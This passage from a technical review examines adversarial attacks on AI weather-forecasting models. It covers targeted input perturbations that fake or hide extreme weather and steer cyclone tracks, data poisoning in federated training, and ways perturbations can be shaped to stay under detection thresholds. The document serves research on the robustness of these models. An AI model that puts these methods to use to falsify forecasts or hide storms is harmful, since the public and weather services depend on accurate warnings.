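None of the attacks worked well on precipitation. FABLE came no closer to the chosen amount than random noise did, and ALA was only about 9% closer. Its advantage over noise was that it did far less damage to the rest of the forecast. In GenCast, by contrast, rain was the easiest variable to fake, so how easily rain can be faked may depend on the model, the data or the method of attack.

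We can learn little about weather from the solar-radiation result. The paper identifies this variable by the ERA5 code for sunlight arriving at the top of the atmosphere. This sunlight depends on the date and the position of the Sun, so anyone could catch a false forecast with a short calculation.

### Confining the change to one variable and one region

FABLE can still change the input anywhere on the map. Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Fails*, restricted the attacker further with a method called WAAPO. They attacked FourCastNet at its full quarter-degree resolution, with 20 weather variables.

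The attack pushed FourCastNet's 24-hour forecast towards the weather state expected at 120 hours. Both times fall at the same hour of the day and in the same season, so the attack had to replace one day's weather pattern with another, not create an extreme. With no limits on the perturbation, the altered 24-hour temperature forecast was closer to the 120-hour target than to the true weather at 24 hours.

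Arif and colleagues then let the attacker change only the temperature two metres above the ground, resetting the changes to the other 19 variables to zero after each step. The result was similar to the unlimited attack's. Changing a single variable leaves fewer altered fields for a forecaster to notice, but it can break the usual relation between temperature, pressure and wind, which a consistency check might detect.

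For the regional test, a mask also removed every change outside a rectangle over South America. The region was large, about 50° of longitude by 75° of latitude. Without further limits the changes formed a clearly visible patch, so the team added a smoothness penalty:

penalty = 0.01 × max(0, TV(Z) − τ)

TV, or total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring points of a weather field Z, so a jagged field has a high value. The threshold τ is the average TV over a five-day forecast, so the penalty is zero until a field becomes rougher than that average. A similar penalty applies to values above the highest in that forecast. With the smoothness penalty, the attacker's changes became more diffuse and blended into the surrounding data.

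The regional attack changed the forecast over South America but did not reproduce the target temperature pattern. Arif and colleagues suspect that FourCastNet mixes information between regions at each forecast step, which weakens a local change. An attacker who controls the data for only one region may therefore be able to make that region's forecast wrong without choosing how it is wrong.

Their claim that the changes are smaller than ordinary noise depends on how the changes are measured. They compare the total size of the perturbation with that of noise added to all 20 variables over the whole globe. By that measure, the one-variable change was 57% as large as the noise and the regional change about 11%. But the attack concentrated its changes in one field. Within the values it altered, the same figures imply changes about two and a half times as large as the noise in the one-variable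 test and about twice as large in the regional test.

The study also describes only one initial state, the first in its 2018 data, and presents the altered forecasts as maps without an error score. It shows that these attacks can work on FourCastNet but does not establish how often they succeed.

### Choosing a cyclone's track

Temperature maps usually undergo further processing. For tropical cyclones, a separate program called a tracker reads the forecast and draws the storm's path. In *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models*, Deng, Santos and colleagues (2025) tried to control that path, using GraphCast as the emulator and TempestExtremes, which is widely used, as the tracker.

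TempestExtremes detects storms with fixed rules, such as requiring a pressure minimum with a warm core. Its output at each point is either storm or no storm, so it has no useful gradient. The team therefore trained a second network to imitate TempestExtremes and computed gradients through that network. Fewer than one grid point in 10,000 contains a cyclone, and when the team trained the network with storms marked as single points, it produced false detections all over the globe. They solved this by marking a small disc around each storm, with values that fade away from the centre.

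Cyc-Attack works in two stages. It first edits GraphCast's finished forecast until the tracker outputs the desired path. It then searches for an altered initial state from which GraphCast would produce a similar forecast. In nine-and-a-half-day forecasts of ten major cyclones, editing the finished forecast reproduced 75% of the target tracks. Altering only the initial state reproduced 65%, compared with 4% for ALA. A track counted as reproduced if at least half of its points lay within 2° of the forecast path. The attacker could change any input value by up to three standard deviations, although the average change was much smaller.

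The attack's success depended on how far it had to move the storm in the forecast. For Hurricane Zeta of 2020, the team tried four false tracks at different average distances from the original. At 755 km, the original storm disappeared from the forecast, but no storm appeared on the target track. At 480 km, the forecast storm followed only the first part of the target track. The attack succeeded at 240 km and 180 km. It could also erase the storm from the forecast. These results suggest that hiding a storm is easier than moving it a long way, but they come from only one hurricane.

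### Corrupting the training data

These are all evasion attacks. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Federated Learning for Temperature Forecasting*, Chichifoi, Merizzi and Colajanni (2025) instead studied data poisoning in a system that many participants train together.

In federated learning, each participant trains a copy of the network on its own data and sends only the resulting parameters to a central server. The server averages the parameters and sends the result back for another round of training. Weather institutes could train a joint model this way without sharing their observations. However, a dishonest participant is harder to detect because the server has no access to the data.

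Chichifoi and colleagues divided part of Europe into nine tiles and gave one to each of nine simulated participants. The network took two temperature maps as input and predicted the temperature three hours later. The team corrupted one, three or five participants, either from the start or halfway through the ten training rounds. They tested two kinds of corruption, for a total of 12 runs.

In one kind of attack, the corrupted participants trained on temperatures 2 °C too low. A single participant, 11% of the total, lowered the joint model's forecasts by about 1.9 °C when it used these false temperatures from the start, and five participants lowered them by 2.1 °C. A bias like this could hide a warming trend.

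One participant had a surprisingly large effect. If averaging the parameters worked like averaging the forecasts, one participant in nine with a 2 °C bias would shift the result by only about 0.2 °C. Chichifoi and colleagues argue that the bias builds up because the server includes it in every round, but the eight honest participants also counteract it in every round. Someone should replicate this result before others rely on it.

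The other kind of corruption put a square of extreme heat in the corner of each corrupted participant's training maps. The number of corrupted participants mattered much more here. The mean squared error rose from 4.1 to 4.3 with one corrupted participant, 4.7 with three, and 22.2 with five, a majority.

The team also tried a common safeguard, which discards the most extreme parameter values before averaging. It almost eliminated the cold bias, even with five corrupted participants, although the 20% setting is too low to exclude five participants out of nine. But it made the hot square attack more damaging, raising the error from 4.7 to 33.4 with three corrupted participants. Chichifoi and colleagues explain that weather differs between regions, so the safeguard can discard uncorrupted contributions and keep corrupted ones.

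These results apply to joint training schemes, which researchers have tried for short-range rain forecasts from radar, among other uses. They do not apply to GraphCast, GenCast or AIFS, which were trained mainly on one central archive, ERA5.

### What the attackers knew

The researchers had the emulator's parameters in each of the evasion attacks above. The cyclone study comes closest to a black-box attack, but only the tracker was a black box. For comparison, Deng and colleagues also tried a method that estimates gradients from repeated queries. It reproduced none of the target tracks after about an hour and a half of computing on the ten major cyclones.

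There is also little evidence on transferred attacks, which an attacker computes on one model and uses on another. The rain perturbations that Ueyama and colleagues tried on GraphCast gave mixed results. The FABLE paper leaves black-box and transferred attacks to future work. Arif and colleagues list GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and ClimaX as candidates for later tests of WAAPO.

The studies differ greatly in how many cases support them, as this table shows. It includes the GenCast experiments for comparison.

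| Study | Model | Access | Target | Cases tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imgrund and colleagues | GenCast | White-box | False extremes of wind, temperature or rain; hiding or moving real disasters | 100 places, with three variables each; three disasters |
| Ueyama and colleagues | GenCast | White-box | Removing extreme rain | 219 rain events |
| Zhang and colleagues | FourCastNet | White-box | Any large error | One forecast shown as a map |
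| Deng and colleagues, FABLE | CLCRN and a retrained FourCastNet | White-box | A chosen value at a chosen place | 15,600 tests, from 156 different inputs |
| Arif and colleagues, WAAPO | FourCastNet | White-box | Weather of a later day | One initial state |
| Deng and colleagues, Cyc-Attack | GraphCast with a cyclone tracker | White-box emulator, black-box tracker | A chosen cyclone track | Ten cyclones for attacks on the input |
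| Chichifoi and colleagues | Temperature network with nine participants | Control of one, three or five participants' training | A cold bias or a false hot area | 12 training runs |

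## How is the success of an attack measured, and do the numbers compare?

An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the network names the wrong object. Every weather forecast is wrong by some amount, so researchers must decide how large a change in the forecast counts as success and how small a change in the input counts as hidden. The teams that attacked weather emulators made these decisions differently, so nobody can rank the attacks by their published figures.

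### Measuring the false forecast

Imgrund and colleagues compared the change in GenCast's forecast with a threshold for extreme weather. The threshold is a departure from the normal value for the place and date, whereas the reported change appears to be a difference from GenCast's unaltered forecast. If the unaltered forecast for a city is 5 °C below normal, an attack that adds 15 °C makes it only 10 °C above normal. Averaged over randomly chosen dates, these departures from normal should roughly cancel, but they can determine whether an individual forecast crosses the threshold.

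The results are averages over all target places, with a 90% confidence interval for the average, and do not include the share of attacks that crossed the threshold. The average can exceed the threshold even when half the attacks fail. For example, if the threshold is 10 metres per second, and five attacks add 20 and five add 2, the average is 11. At the full budget, the average increase in rain was more than three times the threshold, so most attacks on rain probably succeeded. At about 0.08% added noise, the average changes in wind and temperature only just reach their thresholds, so many attacks may have fallen short.

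Deng and colleagues set no success threshold for FABLE and instead add up the absolute differences between the altered forecast and the attacker's target, once for the points inside the target region and once for all the others. These sums grow with the number of points. The North American target was a single city, while the global target was a grid point and its eight neighbours, so a larger error in the global tests does not mean the attack worked less well there.

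A fraction would be easier to compare:

share achieved = 1 − (distance from the target after the attack) / (distance before the attack)

The fraction of the requested change that an attack achieves is 1 if the forecast hits the target exactly, 0 if its distance from the target is unchanged, and negative if it moves away. Deng and colleagues do not report the distance before the attack, but one of their side tests allows an estimate. For North American temperature, they made the penalty on input changes so strong that the input hardly changed, and the error at the target was 2.05. With the normal penalty it was 0.39, so the attack achieved at least about 80% of the requested change.

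There is no such test for precipitation, where FABLE, random noise and the one-step method all left an error of about 70. If an unaltered input would give the same error, FABLE barely moved the precipitation forecast towards its target.

In the same side test, the error outside the target rose from 1.36 to 4.29 when the input hardly changed. An untouched forecast should have no error there by Deng and colleagues' definition. The error probably rose because they smoothed each false value into neighbouring days and places, and some of this smoothing counts as outside the target. If so, the figure partly measures damage to the rest of the forecast and partly whether the attack worked.

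In the WAAPO study, Arif and colleagues used the squared distance between the forecast and the target weather to guide the attack, but they judged the outcome from maps. The cyclone-track study and the Japanese rain study counted successes case by case, but their success rates are not comparable either, because one counts storm tracks that lie within 2° of the target for half their length and the other counts rain totals below 67 mm.

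### Measuring the change to the input

The studies also measure the size of a perturbation in different ways. The table shows why this matters by comparing two changes to a set of 100 temperatures. The first changes a single value by 1 °C. The second raises half the values by 0.1 °C and lowers the rest by 0.1 °C.

| Measure | One value changed by 1 °C | All values changed by 0.1 °C | Where it appears |
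|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change | 1 °C | 0.1 °C | The limit in the one-step attack on FourCastNet and in FABLE |
| Average absolute change | 0.01 °C | 0.1 °C | FABLE's results |
| Root mean square, or standard deviation | 0.1 °C | 0.1 °C | WAAPO's results and the GenCast budget |

The single altered value is ten times as large as the widespread change when measured by the largest change, a tenth as large when measured by the average change, and equally large when measured by the root mean square. An attacker who is limited on only one of these measures can choose the kind of change that scores low on it.

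Size is not the only thing that could give an attack away, so Deng and colleagues also measured whether the altered input keeps its natural patterns. For patterns in space they used Moran's I, a standard measure of how much nearby places resemble each other:

I = (n / W) × Σ w_ij (x_i − m)(x_j − m) / Σ (x_i − m)²

Here x_i is the value at point i, m is the mean over all n points, w_ij is one divided by the distance between points i and j, and W is the sum of these weights. I is high when nearby places have similar temperatures, and close to zero when the values are scattered at random. For patterns in time, the team measured how closely each place's values follow its values one or more steps earlier. An attack's score is the average difference between the altered input and the original.

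On global temperature, FABLE disturbed patterns in time less than half as much as ALA (0.029 against 0.074), the attack from renewable-energy forecasting, and the two attacks disturbed patterns in space about equally. On North American temperature, ALA disturbed patterns in space less than FABLE did (0.046 against 0.062), although FABLE was designed to preserve them.

A weather service could not calculate these scores, because it would have only the altered data and not the original. A defender could instead compare today's value of I with its normal day-to-day range. Both scores also assess each variable separately, so they cannot reveal winds that are inconsistent with the pressure. Deng and colleagues leave consistency between variables to future work.

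Combining such scores can also produce a misleading ranking. Deng and colleagues rank the attacks by counting first places across four forecast variables and five measures, and FABLE ranks first with 11 out of 20. But three of the five measures reward an input that stays close to the original, so an attack that changed nothing would take 12 first places and rank above FABLE.

### Converting WAAPO's ratio to degrees

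Researchers usually standardise weather data before giving them to a network, subtracting each variable's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Deng and colleagues list a standard deviation of 21.05 °C for temperature near the ground in the global data.

The published statistics for the North American temperatures are not reliable enough for a safe conversion. The listed standard deviation is 38.33 °C, but half the values lie between about 2 °C and 20 °C, and none is below −41 °C or above 42 °C. Data with these limits and the listed mean cannot have a standard deviation above about 31 °C, so the published standard deviation must be wrong or include values that the other statistics leave out.

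Arif and colleagues describe the size of their perturbation δ with a ratio:

ratio = ‖δ‖ / ‖0.3 × random noise‖

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of all the squared values. The random noise has a standard deviation of 1 before the multiplication by 0.3. By their formula it covers all 20 variables on a grid of 721 by 1,440 points, which makes the denominator about

0.3 × √(721 × 1,440 × 20) ≈ 1,367

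When the attack could change only temperature, the ratio was 0.565, so ‖δ‖ was about 772. But this total belongs to one variable with 1,038,240 grid points, not to 20. The typical change at a point was therefore

772 / √1,038,240 ≈ 0.76

which is the same as 0.565 × 0.3 × √20. The noise changed each value by only 0.3, so the factor between them is about 2.5.

The paper does not state the unit of these numbers, but its smoothness limits indicate standard deviations. For temperature near the ground, the differences between neighbouring points add up to 27,920 over the whole map, or about 0.03 per grid point. A difference of 0.03 °C would be too small to be believable for places some 28 km apart, whereas 0.03 standard deviations is about 0.6 °C, which is believable.

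With the standard deviation from the FABLE paper, 0.76 converts to about 16 °C. The attack on South America had a ratio of 0.105 over a patch of 200 by 300 points, which the same calculation converts to about 12 °C. If these figures are right, the changes were clearly perceptible, however smooth they looked on a map.

On a more favourable reading, Arif and colleagues compared the perturbation with noise in temperature alone, and the typical change was 0.565 × 0.3, or 0.17 standard deviations. That is still about 3.6 °C at every point on Earth.

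Random noise of 0.3 standard deviations is a lenient benchmark for judging whether a perturbation is hard to see. For temperature, this noise is more than 6 °C, much more than the error of an ordinary thermometer, so a perturbation can be smaller than the noise and still be easy to see.

### What the GenCast percentages mean

Imgrund and colleagues write in their abstract that their perturbations "change less than 0.1 % of the measurements". The percentage is a level of noise, and the attack may change every value, but a reader would take the phrase to mean that at least 999 of every 1,000 values stay the same. The wording may have misled Deng and colleagues, who list this attack on GenCast among those that change only certain patches of the map, although only its target was local.

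The Berlin team based its budget for noise in the finished grid on one satellite's share of the observations. About 100 meteorological satellites supply ECMWF with data, so the team attributed roughly 1% of the total observation error to an average satellite. Because observation error is usually larger than background error, the team used background error as a cautious yardstick and set the limit at 0.25%.

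It remains unclear what the 0.25% is a percentage of. Imgrund and colleagues write that they limit the increase in noise to 0.25% of the standard deviation of the background error. Taken literally, this means that the perturbation's standard deviation, ε, is 0.0025 times that of the background error, σ_b. However, their graphs show an "increase in noise", which could instead mean growth in the total. Imgrund and colleagues' slides for a talk on the attack treat the perturbation as a second, independent source of noise, and independent errors combine through their squares:

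total variance = σ_b² + ε²

Because ε is squared, a perturbation can be fairly large before the total variance grows noticeably. If ε is 5% of σ_b, the total grows by only 0.25%. The next table gives the full budget for a hypothetical variable whose background error has a standard deviation of 1 °C. The last column is for an attacker who changes only 100 grid points.

| Meaning of 0.25% | Typical change over the whole grid | Typical change if confined to 100 points |
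|---|---|---|
| Size of the perturbation relative to the background error | 0.0025 °C | 0.06 °C |
| Growth in the variance of the total noise | 0.05 °C | 1.3 °C |
| Growth in the standard deviation of the total noise | 0.07 °C | 1.8 °C |

The paper's results suggest that the budget refers to growth in the total variance. Imgrund and colleagues calculated how often a statistical test would detect each attack from the extra variance it adds to more than five million values. If the budget is read literally, using all of it would raise the variance by 0.0006%, while an estimate from five million values is uncertain by about 0.06%. The test would then detect attacks within the budget no more often than it raises false alarms. Yet the calculated detection rates for the team's own attack range from 0.2% for rain to 3.1% for wind. The rate is 46% for the older DP-Attacker, which on average also reached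 the temperature threshold within the budget. Growth of 0.25% in the variance would be about four times the uncertainty, which fits these rates much better.

The perturbations were therefore probably 20 to 28 times larger than a literal reading of the sentence implies. They were still small on average, at 5% to 7% of the background error for the full budget and about 3% to 4% for the 0.08% that produced extreme wind and temperature.

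The average can hide much larger local changes, as the last column of the table shows. The budget limits the standard deviation over 65,160 grid points, which amounts to a limit on the sum of the squared changes. An attacker who leaves all but 100 points alone can spend the whole sum there, so each change can be larger by a factor of

√(65,160 / 100) ≈ 25.5

Raising half of the 100 values and lowering the other half keeps the mean at zero, as the rules require. Near the equator, 100 points cover a square about 1,100 km wide, roughly the size of a large storm. If the budget refers to growth in the total noise, a perturbation confined to that area would exceed the usual background error there, and a local check might detect it.

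The GenCast attack probably concentrates its changes somewhat. Unlike the sign method, it keeps the proportions of the gradient, so the most influential places receive the largest changes. Imgrund and colleagues report the overall strength of their perturbations but not the size of the largest changes, which would show how conspicuous the perturbations were.

### Missing controls, success rates and warnings

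A control with random noise of the same size shows whether an attack works because of its pattern or because any change that large would disturb the forecast. The test of the one-step attack on FourCastNet included such a control. Imgrund and colleagues compared their method with two older attacks but report no test with random noise. Because GenCast's forecasts are partly random, the median of five forecasts shifts somewhat by chance. Chance cannot plausibly explain an average increase of 30 metres per second, but a control would help interpret the results at the smallest budgets.

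On average, the random noise in the FABLE study changed the input about four times as much as FABLE's attack did for North American temperature, about 20 times as much for precipitation and global temperature, and 64 times as much for solar radiation. The enormous errors that the noise caused outside the target region therefore reflect its size as well as its lack of a pattern.

Arif and colleagues rely on an earlier test by FourCastNet's developers, who added noise of 0.3 standard deviations and found that the mean of many noisy forecasts stayed close to the original forecast. Averaging partly cancels the errors in individual forecasts, but WAAPO alters a single forecast. A fair control would be to add random noise of the same size as the attack to the same variable and region, and run the model once.

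Success rates also need a margin of error. If an attack succeeds in six of ten independent cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 31% to 83%. With 60 successes in 100 cases, the interval narrows to between 50% and 69%. Even 219 successes without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 1.4%.

Deng and colleagues repeated their tests five times with new false values but the same weather inputs, and the margins they report are the spread between the five averages. For FABLE's error at the target in North American temperature, this spread is only 0.0006 around an average of 0.3745. The choice of false value therefore hardly affects the average error, but the spread doesn't measure how much the error would vary with other weather.

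Results at a single budget can also mislead. When Deng and colleagues raised the budget for three existing attacks on rain forecasts, the forecasts came closer to the target, but errors elsewhere grew and the altered inputs looked less like the originals. Imgrund and colleagues tested a range of budgets, which shows how the effect grows with the noise. If other teams did the same and expressed each budget as a fraction of the background error for each variable, their curves would be comparable. They would still need to report the largest local change.

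None of the studies measured whether a false forecast would lead to a false warning. Imgrund and colleagues write that their extreme events would trigger early-warning systems, but they did not run such a system. They expect later statistical corrections to make little difference because the corrections would start from the altered forecast, but this is also untested. A direct test would pass altered and unaltered forecasts through the same warning rules and count the false and missed warnings.

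Judging an attack by the median of five forecasts, as in the GenCast study, could be a stricter test of inventing a storm than of hiding one. An attack that invents a storm must put it into at least three of the forecasts, which is demanding. An attack that hides a storm need only remove it from three, and the other two could still show it. A forecaster who saw that 40% chance of a destructive cyclone would probably issue a warning, even though the median showed calm weather.

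## Do the attacks exploit errors in the network or the atmosphere's own sensitivity?

The atmosphere is chaotic, so two almost identical states can develop into very different weather. A good forecast model should therefore respond strongly to some small changes in its initial state. If a perturbation makes an emulator forecast a false storm, the network may have made an error that the real atmosphere's behavior doesn't explain. But the real atmosphere might also have produced a storm from the altered state, in which case the emulator responded correctly to an incorrect initial state.

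The public would receive a false forecast in both cases, but the cause affects how a weather service can respond. If the network is at fault, a physics-based model started from the same altered data should not show the false storm, and forecasters could notice the disagreement. Better training might also remove the fault. If the atmosphere is sensitive enough for the altered data to produce the storm, both kinds of model would show it, and a network trained to ignore the change would make worse forecasts on ordinary days. A single attack could also exploit both.

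### How meteorologists find the fastest-growing perturbations

Long before anyone attacked an emulator, meteorologists wanted to know which small errors in the initial state would grow fastest. For a very small perturbation δ, the change in the forecast is approximately Mδ, where the matrix M holds the effect of every input value on every forecast value. The fastest-growing pattern is the δ that solves

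maximise ‖Mδ‖ / ‖δ‖

Meteorologists call this pattern the leading singular vector. With five million input values, M would have 25 trillion entries, so nobody writes it out. A program called the tangent-linear model calculates Mδ for any δ, and the adjoint model works backward from the forecast by applying the transpose of M. A computer can start from almost any pattern, run the two programs in turn, scale the result back to its original size and repeat until the pattern gradually turns into the leading singular vector. An attack on an emulator uses much the same cycle, with the network's gradient in place of the adjoint model.

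ECMWF uses singular vectors to create starting differences between the members of its physics-based ensemble, as Pu, Mu and colleagues (2026) note in *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone*. The method assumes that doubling a perturbation doubles its effect, which holds only for small perturbations and short forecasts. In 2003, Mu and two co-authors dropped this assumption and used the full forecast model f:

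maximise ‖f(X + δ) − f(X)‖, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

This is the same problem as an untargeted attack on an emulator. Meteorologists usually measure the size of δ by its energy, and they solve the problem to improve forecasts, for example by finding where extra observations would help most.

A strong response to a calculated perturbation therefore does not prove that the model is faulty. Suppose every perturbation is a mixture of 100 independent patterns, one of which grows tenfold in two days while the other 99 shrink by half. After two days, a perturbation with equal amounts of all 100 is only about 12% larger, while one made entirely of the growing pattern is ten times as large.

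A perturbation from a physics-based model doesn't always reveal something about the atmosphere either. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, recount how meteorologists in the 1990s tried to recover the errors in an analysis by using adjoint models to find the changes to the initial state that would most reduce the error of a two-day forecast. Later work showed that different measures of forecast error led to very different changes with similar benefits, and that the changes often made the first 12 hours of the forecast worse.

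### Emulators underreact to the tiniest differences

In simulations with physics-based models, tiny differences grow quickly in areas of convection, where warm air rises and water vapour condenses. They then spread to larger weather systems and, after about two weeks, to planetary-scale patterns, as Selz and Craig describe in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026). This is the butterfly effect in its strict sense. The smaller the initial difference, the faster it grows at first, so each improvement in measurement extends the useful forecast by less than the one before.

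Emulators lack this effect. Selz and Craig found in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2023) that tiny differences grew only slowly in an emulator. In 2026 they tested several more, and none reproduced the effect in a physically consistent way. Some showed fast early growth, but it came only from numerical noise. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) cites an analysis suggesting that differences in GenCast grow too slowly at the very largest and smallest scales.

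Emulators are still chaotic. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found that larger differences grow exponentially over several days in emulators, much as they do in physics-based models. They trace the missing butterfly effect to training data that leave out small, fast processes. To test this, they ran four published versions of Pangu-Weather with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. In the one-hour version, tiny differences grew almost as fast as in a physics-based model, but its forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 days for the 24-hour version. They do not claim that the one-hour version has the true butterfly effect, partly because the fastest growth was not necessarily where it was raining.

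Emulators do not reproduce the rapid growth of perturbations from convection to larger scales, so a storm that a small perturbation produces in an emulator must come from slower, large-scale growth, which emulators do represent, or from an error in the network. Tests with random perturbations cannot show which of these is the cause, because an attacker looks for rare patterns that random noise almost never contains.

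### Running the altered state through a physics-based model

The most direct test is to start a physics-based model from the same altered initial state. If the false storm appears in that forecast too, the atmosphere's own sensitivity is the likely cause. A fair test would also run the model from the unaltered state, and from that state plus random noise of the same size as the attack, to show what it does without the attack.

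If the storm did not appear in a physics-based model given the same perturbation, the result would be harder to interpret. In the real atmosphere, wind, pressure and temperature are close to balance with one another. A physics-based model may quickly lose a perturbation that breaks this balance, however the emulator responded to it. In their study of rain interventions, Ueyama and colleagues give this as one reason for leaving the test to future work. They add that emulators and physics-based models prepare their input differently, and that physics-based forecasts need careful configuration even without a perturbation.

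Nobody appears to have published this test for an attack on an emulator. Pu and colleagues came closest. They calculated fast-growing perturbations with the emulator FuXi and put them into the physics-based Weather Research and Forecasting model (WRF). They studied 12 tropical cyclones from the western North Pacific between 2020 and 2023, none of them in FuXi's training data. For each storm, they searched for the perturbation that would most change the forecast in a 10° square around the cyclone five days later. They allowed changes only to temperature and wind above the lowest layer of the atmosphere.

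For Typhoon Chanthu, both models had forecast the real track to within 100 km for all five days. The perturbation moved the forecast storm by more than 1,400 km in both. It cooled the air south of the storm's centre, warmed an area about 800 km to the north-west and weakened a trough over western China. Each of these changes would plausibly push the typhoon westward. Across all 12 storms, the calculated perturbations changed the forecast more than random noise did in both FuXi and WRF.

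The random noise is a weak comparison because its values at neighbouring points were unrelated, and such noise tends to fade. Pu and colleagues also tried the errors of a real 36-hour forecast, which have a more natural structure. The calculated perturbations had a larger effect than these errors too, but Pu and colleagues do not list the forecast errors among the perturbations they scaled to equal size.

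The experiment shows that an emulator's gradient can reveal weaknesses that a physics-based model shares. It does not show that the attacks on GenCast or GraphCast exploited such weaknesses, because Pu and colleagues removed patterns smaller than about 200 km from the gradient, which would also remove many errors peculiar to the network. An attacker has no reason to do this, and FABLE is designed to favor fine detail.

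Their perturbations were also larger. The standard size was close to the estimated error of a real analysis, whereas the GenCast perturbations were probably only 5% to 7% of the background error. Pu and colleagues limited the energy, which grows with the square of the amplitude, so their smallest limit, one-eighth of the standard energy, still allowed about 35% of the standard amplitude. At half the standard amplitude, Chanthu's track moved by less than 400 km.

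A comparison of gradients also supports the view that the attacks exploit the atmosphere's own sensitivity. In *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025) calculated which parts of the initial state most affected a 36-hour forecast of Xynthia, a European windstorm. An emulator's gradient and the adjoint of a physics-based model gave very similar patterns, and the perturbations based on them had similar effects. The emulator had learned much the same sensitivities as the physics-based model, although the comparison covered only one storm at a short lead time.

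### Turning Hurricane Fiona toward the United States

Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, came closer to a targeted attack, although they wanted to study disasters that could happen but have not yet. They used NeuralGCM, a hybrid model that solves the equations of motion and corrects the result with a neural network. Hurricane Fiona travelled north to Canada in September 2022, and they searched for a small change to the initial state that would instead bring it, 48 hours later, to where Hurricane Sandy made landfall on the US coast in 2012.

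After 1,000 cycles, the method produced a forecast with a storm of 919 hPa on the US coast, deeper than Sandy's 940 hPa. The unaltered forecast had a storm of 976 hPa near Nova Scotia. Hakim and Agrawal also made 1,000 forecasts with random temperature changes of similar size, and none came close to this result. The same method produced Sandy-like storms from four other hurricanes.

They then gave the altered initial state to two finer versions of NeuralGCM, whose neural networks were trained separately. The storm was slightly weaker, at 927 and 929 hPa, but in almost the same place. An error specific to one network would probably not have carried over so well. Most of the effect came from changes outside the hurricane, especially to a trough in the jet stream that later merged with it.

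Solving the equations of motion therefore does not by itself protect a model from calculated perturbations. However, the search used a 2.8° grid (roughly 300 km), which is too coarse to show a hurricane's core, and Hakim and Agrawal left testing in a high-resolution physics-based model to future work. The change could also be noticeable. It lowered Fiona's initial central pressure by 8 hPa, compared with 0 to 4 hPa for the other four storms.

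### How much of the effect belongs to one model

Other research does the reverse of an attack and looks for changes that make a forecast more accurate. Vonich and Hakim adjusted GraphCast's initial states so that its forecasts followed the weather that ERA5 recorded afterwards. Over 732 start times, this reduced the ten-day forecast error by 86% on average. When they gave the same initial states to Pangu-Weather, the error at day four fell by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast (*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, 2025). If the adjustments had only corrected errors in ERA5, another good model should have benefited about as much as GraphCast did.

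Vonich and Hakim (2026) tried to separate the two parts. For 36 start times, their program kept a change to the initial state only if it improved the forecasts of both models. If a change helped GraphCast alone, the program discarded it and adjusted GraphCast's parameters instead.

| Search method | Error reduction in GraphCast | Error reduction in Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|
| Changes need only help GraphCast | 79% | 14% |
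| Changes must help both models | 31% | 21% |

An unconstrained gradient search therefore finds mostly changes that are specific to one network. Attacks on emulators use the same kind of search, usually without a second model to constrain it, so much of their effect may also depend on the particular network. That would fit the mixed results Ueyama and colleagues got when they tried perturbations designed for GenCast on GraphCast.

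The figures do not directly show how much of an attack's effect comes from network errors and how much from the atmosphere's sensitivity, because correcting a forecast over the whole globe differs from inventing a storm in one place. Pangu-Weather's unaltered forecasts were also better to begin with, which left less room for improvement. Pangu-Weather learned from ERA5 too, so the two emulators may share errors. Vonich and Hakim caution that agreement between them does not prove that the adjusted state is closer to the real atmosphere.

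### Whether the altered weather looks physically possible

A false forecast that breaks the laws of physics would point to an error in the network. Froelich and Engelke could steer the cyclones in GraphCast's forecasts, but doing so blurred them further, even in a version of the model that other researchers had fine-tuned to preserve small-scale detail. Their conference abstract does not give the number of storms or a measure of how unrealistic the fields were.

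The results for track and structure may have different causes. A cyclone's track depends largely on the winds around it, which emulators forecast well, so an attack that moves the storm could be exploiting the atmosphere's real sensitivity. Emulators are known to represent a cyclone's inner structure poorly even without an attack. Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts* (2026) reports that storms generated by AI models departed noticeably, particularly near their centres, from gradient wind balance, the relation between pressure and the circling wind in a mature cyclone. An unrealistic core therefore does not show that the change of track is also unrealistic.

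Ueyama and colleagues tried to avoid unrealistic changes from the start. Instead of adding a perturbation to a finished weather state, they intervene while GenCast is producing that state from noise. At each denoising stage except the last, their program shifts the network's current estimate Ẑ of the clean state:

Z̃ = Ẑ − λg

Here g is the gradient of the average rain later forecast for the target area, and λ sets the strength of the intervention. The remaining denoising stages then draw the shifted state back toward the kinds of weather GenCast learned in training. The perturbation is the difference between the states produced with and without these shifts. The program does not change humidity, because the researchers consider it impractical to remove moisture from the air over the open ocean.

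The table compares this method with the Berlin attack on the same 219 cases of extreme rain. The last column gives the typical error in rain outside the target area as a percentage of the error that the Berlin attack caused.

| Method | Rain removed in target area | Extreme points brought below the threshold | Disturbance elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided, λ = 1,000 | 31% | 78% | 6% |
| Guided, λ = 2,500 | 54% | 94% | 11% |
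| Guided, λ = 5,000 | 72% | 99.7% | 16% |
| Guided, λ = 7,500 | 80% | 100% | 19% |
| Guided, λ = 10,000 | 85% | 100% | 22% |
| Berlin attack | 95% | 100% | 100% |

The guided method can hide every extreme in the forecast while disturbing the forecast for the rest of the world about a fifth as much as the Berlin attack does. This is partly because the Berlin attack removes more rain than it needs to. But even the strongest guided setting, which removes 85% of the rain, causes far less disturbance elsewhere.

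Ueyama and colleagues also compared GenCast's internal values during denoising with those it produces from real weather data. With the Berlin attack, the values moved sharply away from the real ones in the later stages, both inside and outside the target area, while with the guided attack they stayed closer. When they gave the guided perturbations to GraphCast, rain decreased clearly in the Indian and Brazilian examples and partly in the Japanese one, where the Berlin attack had fallen short.

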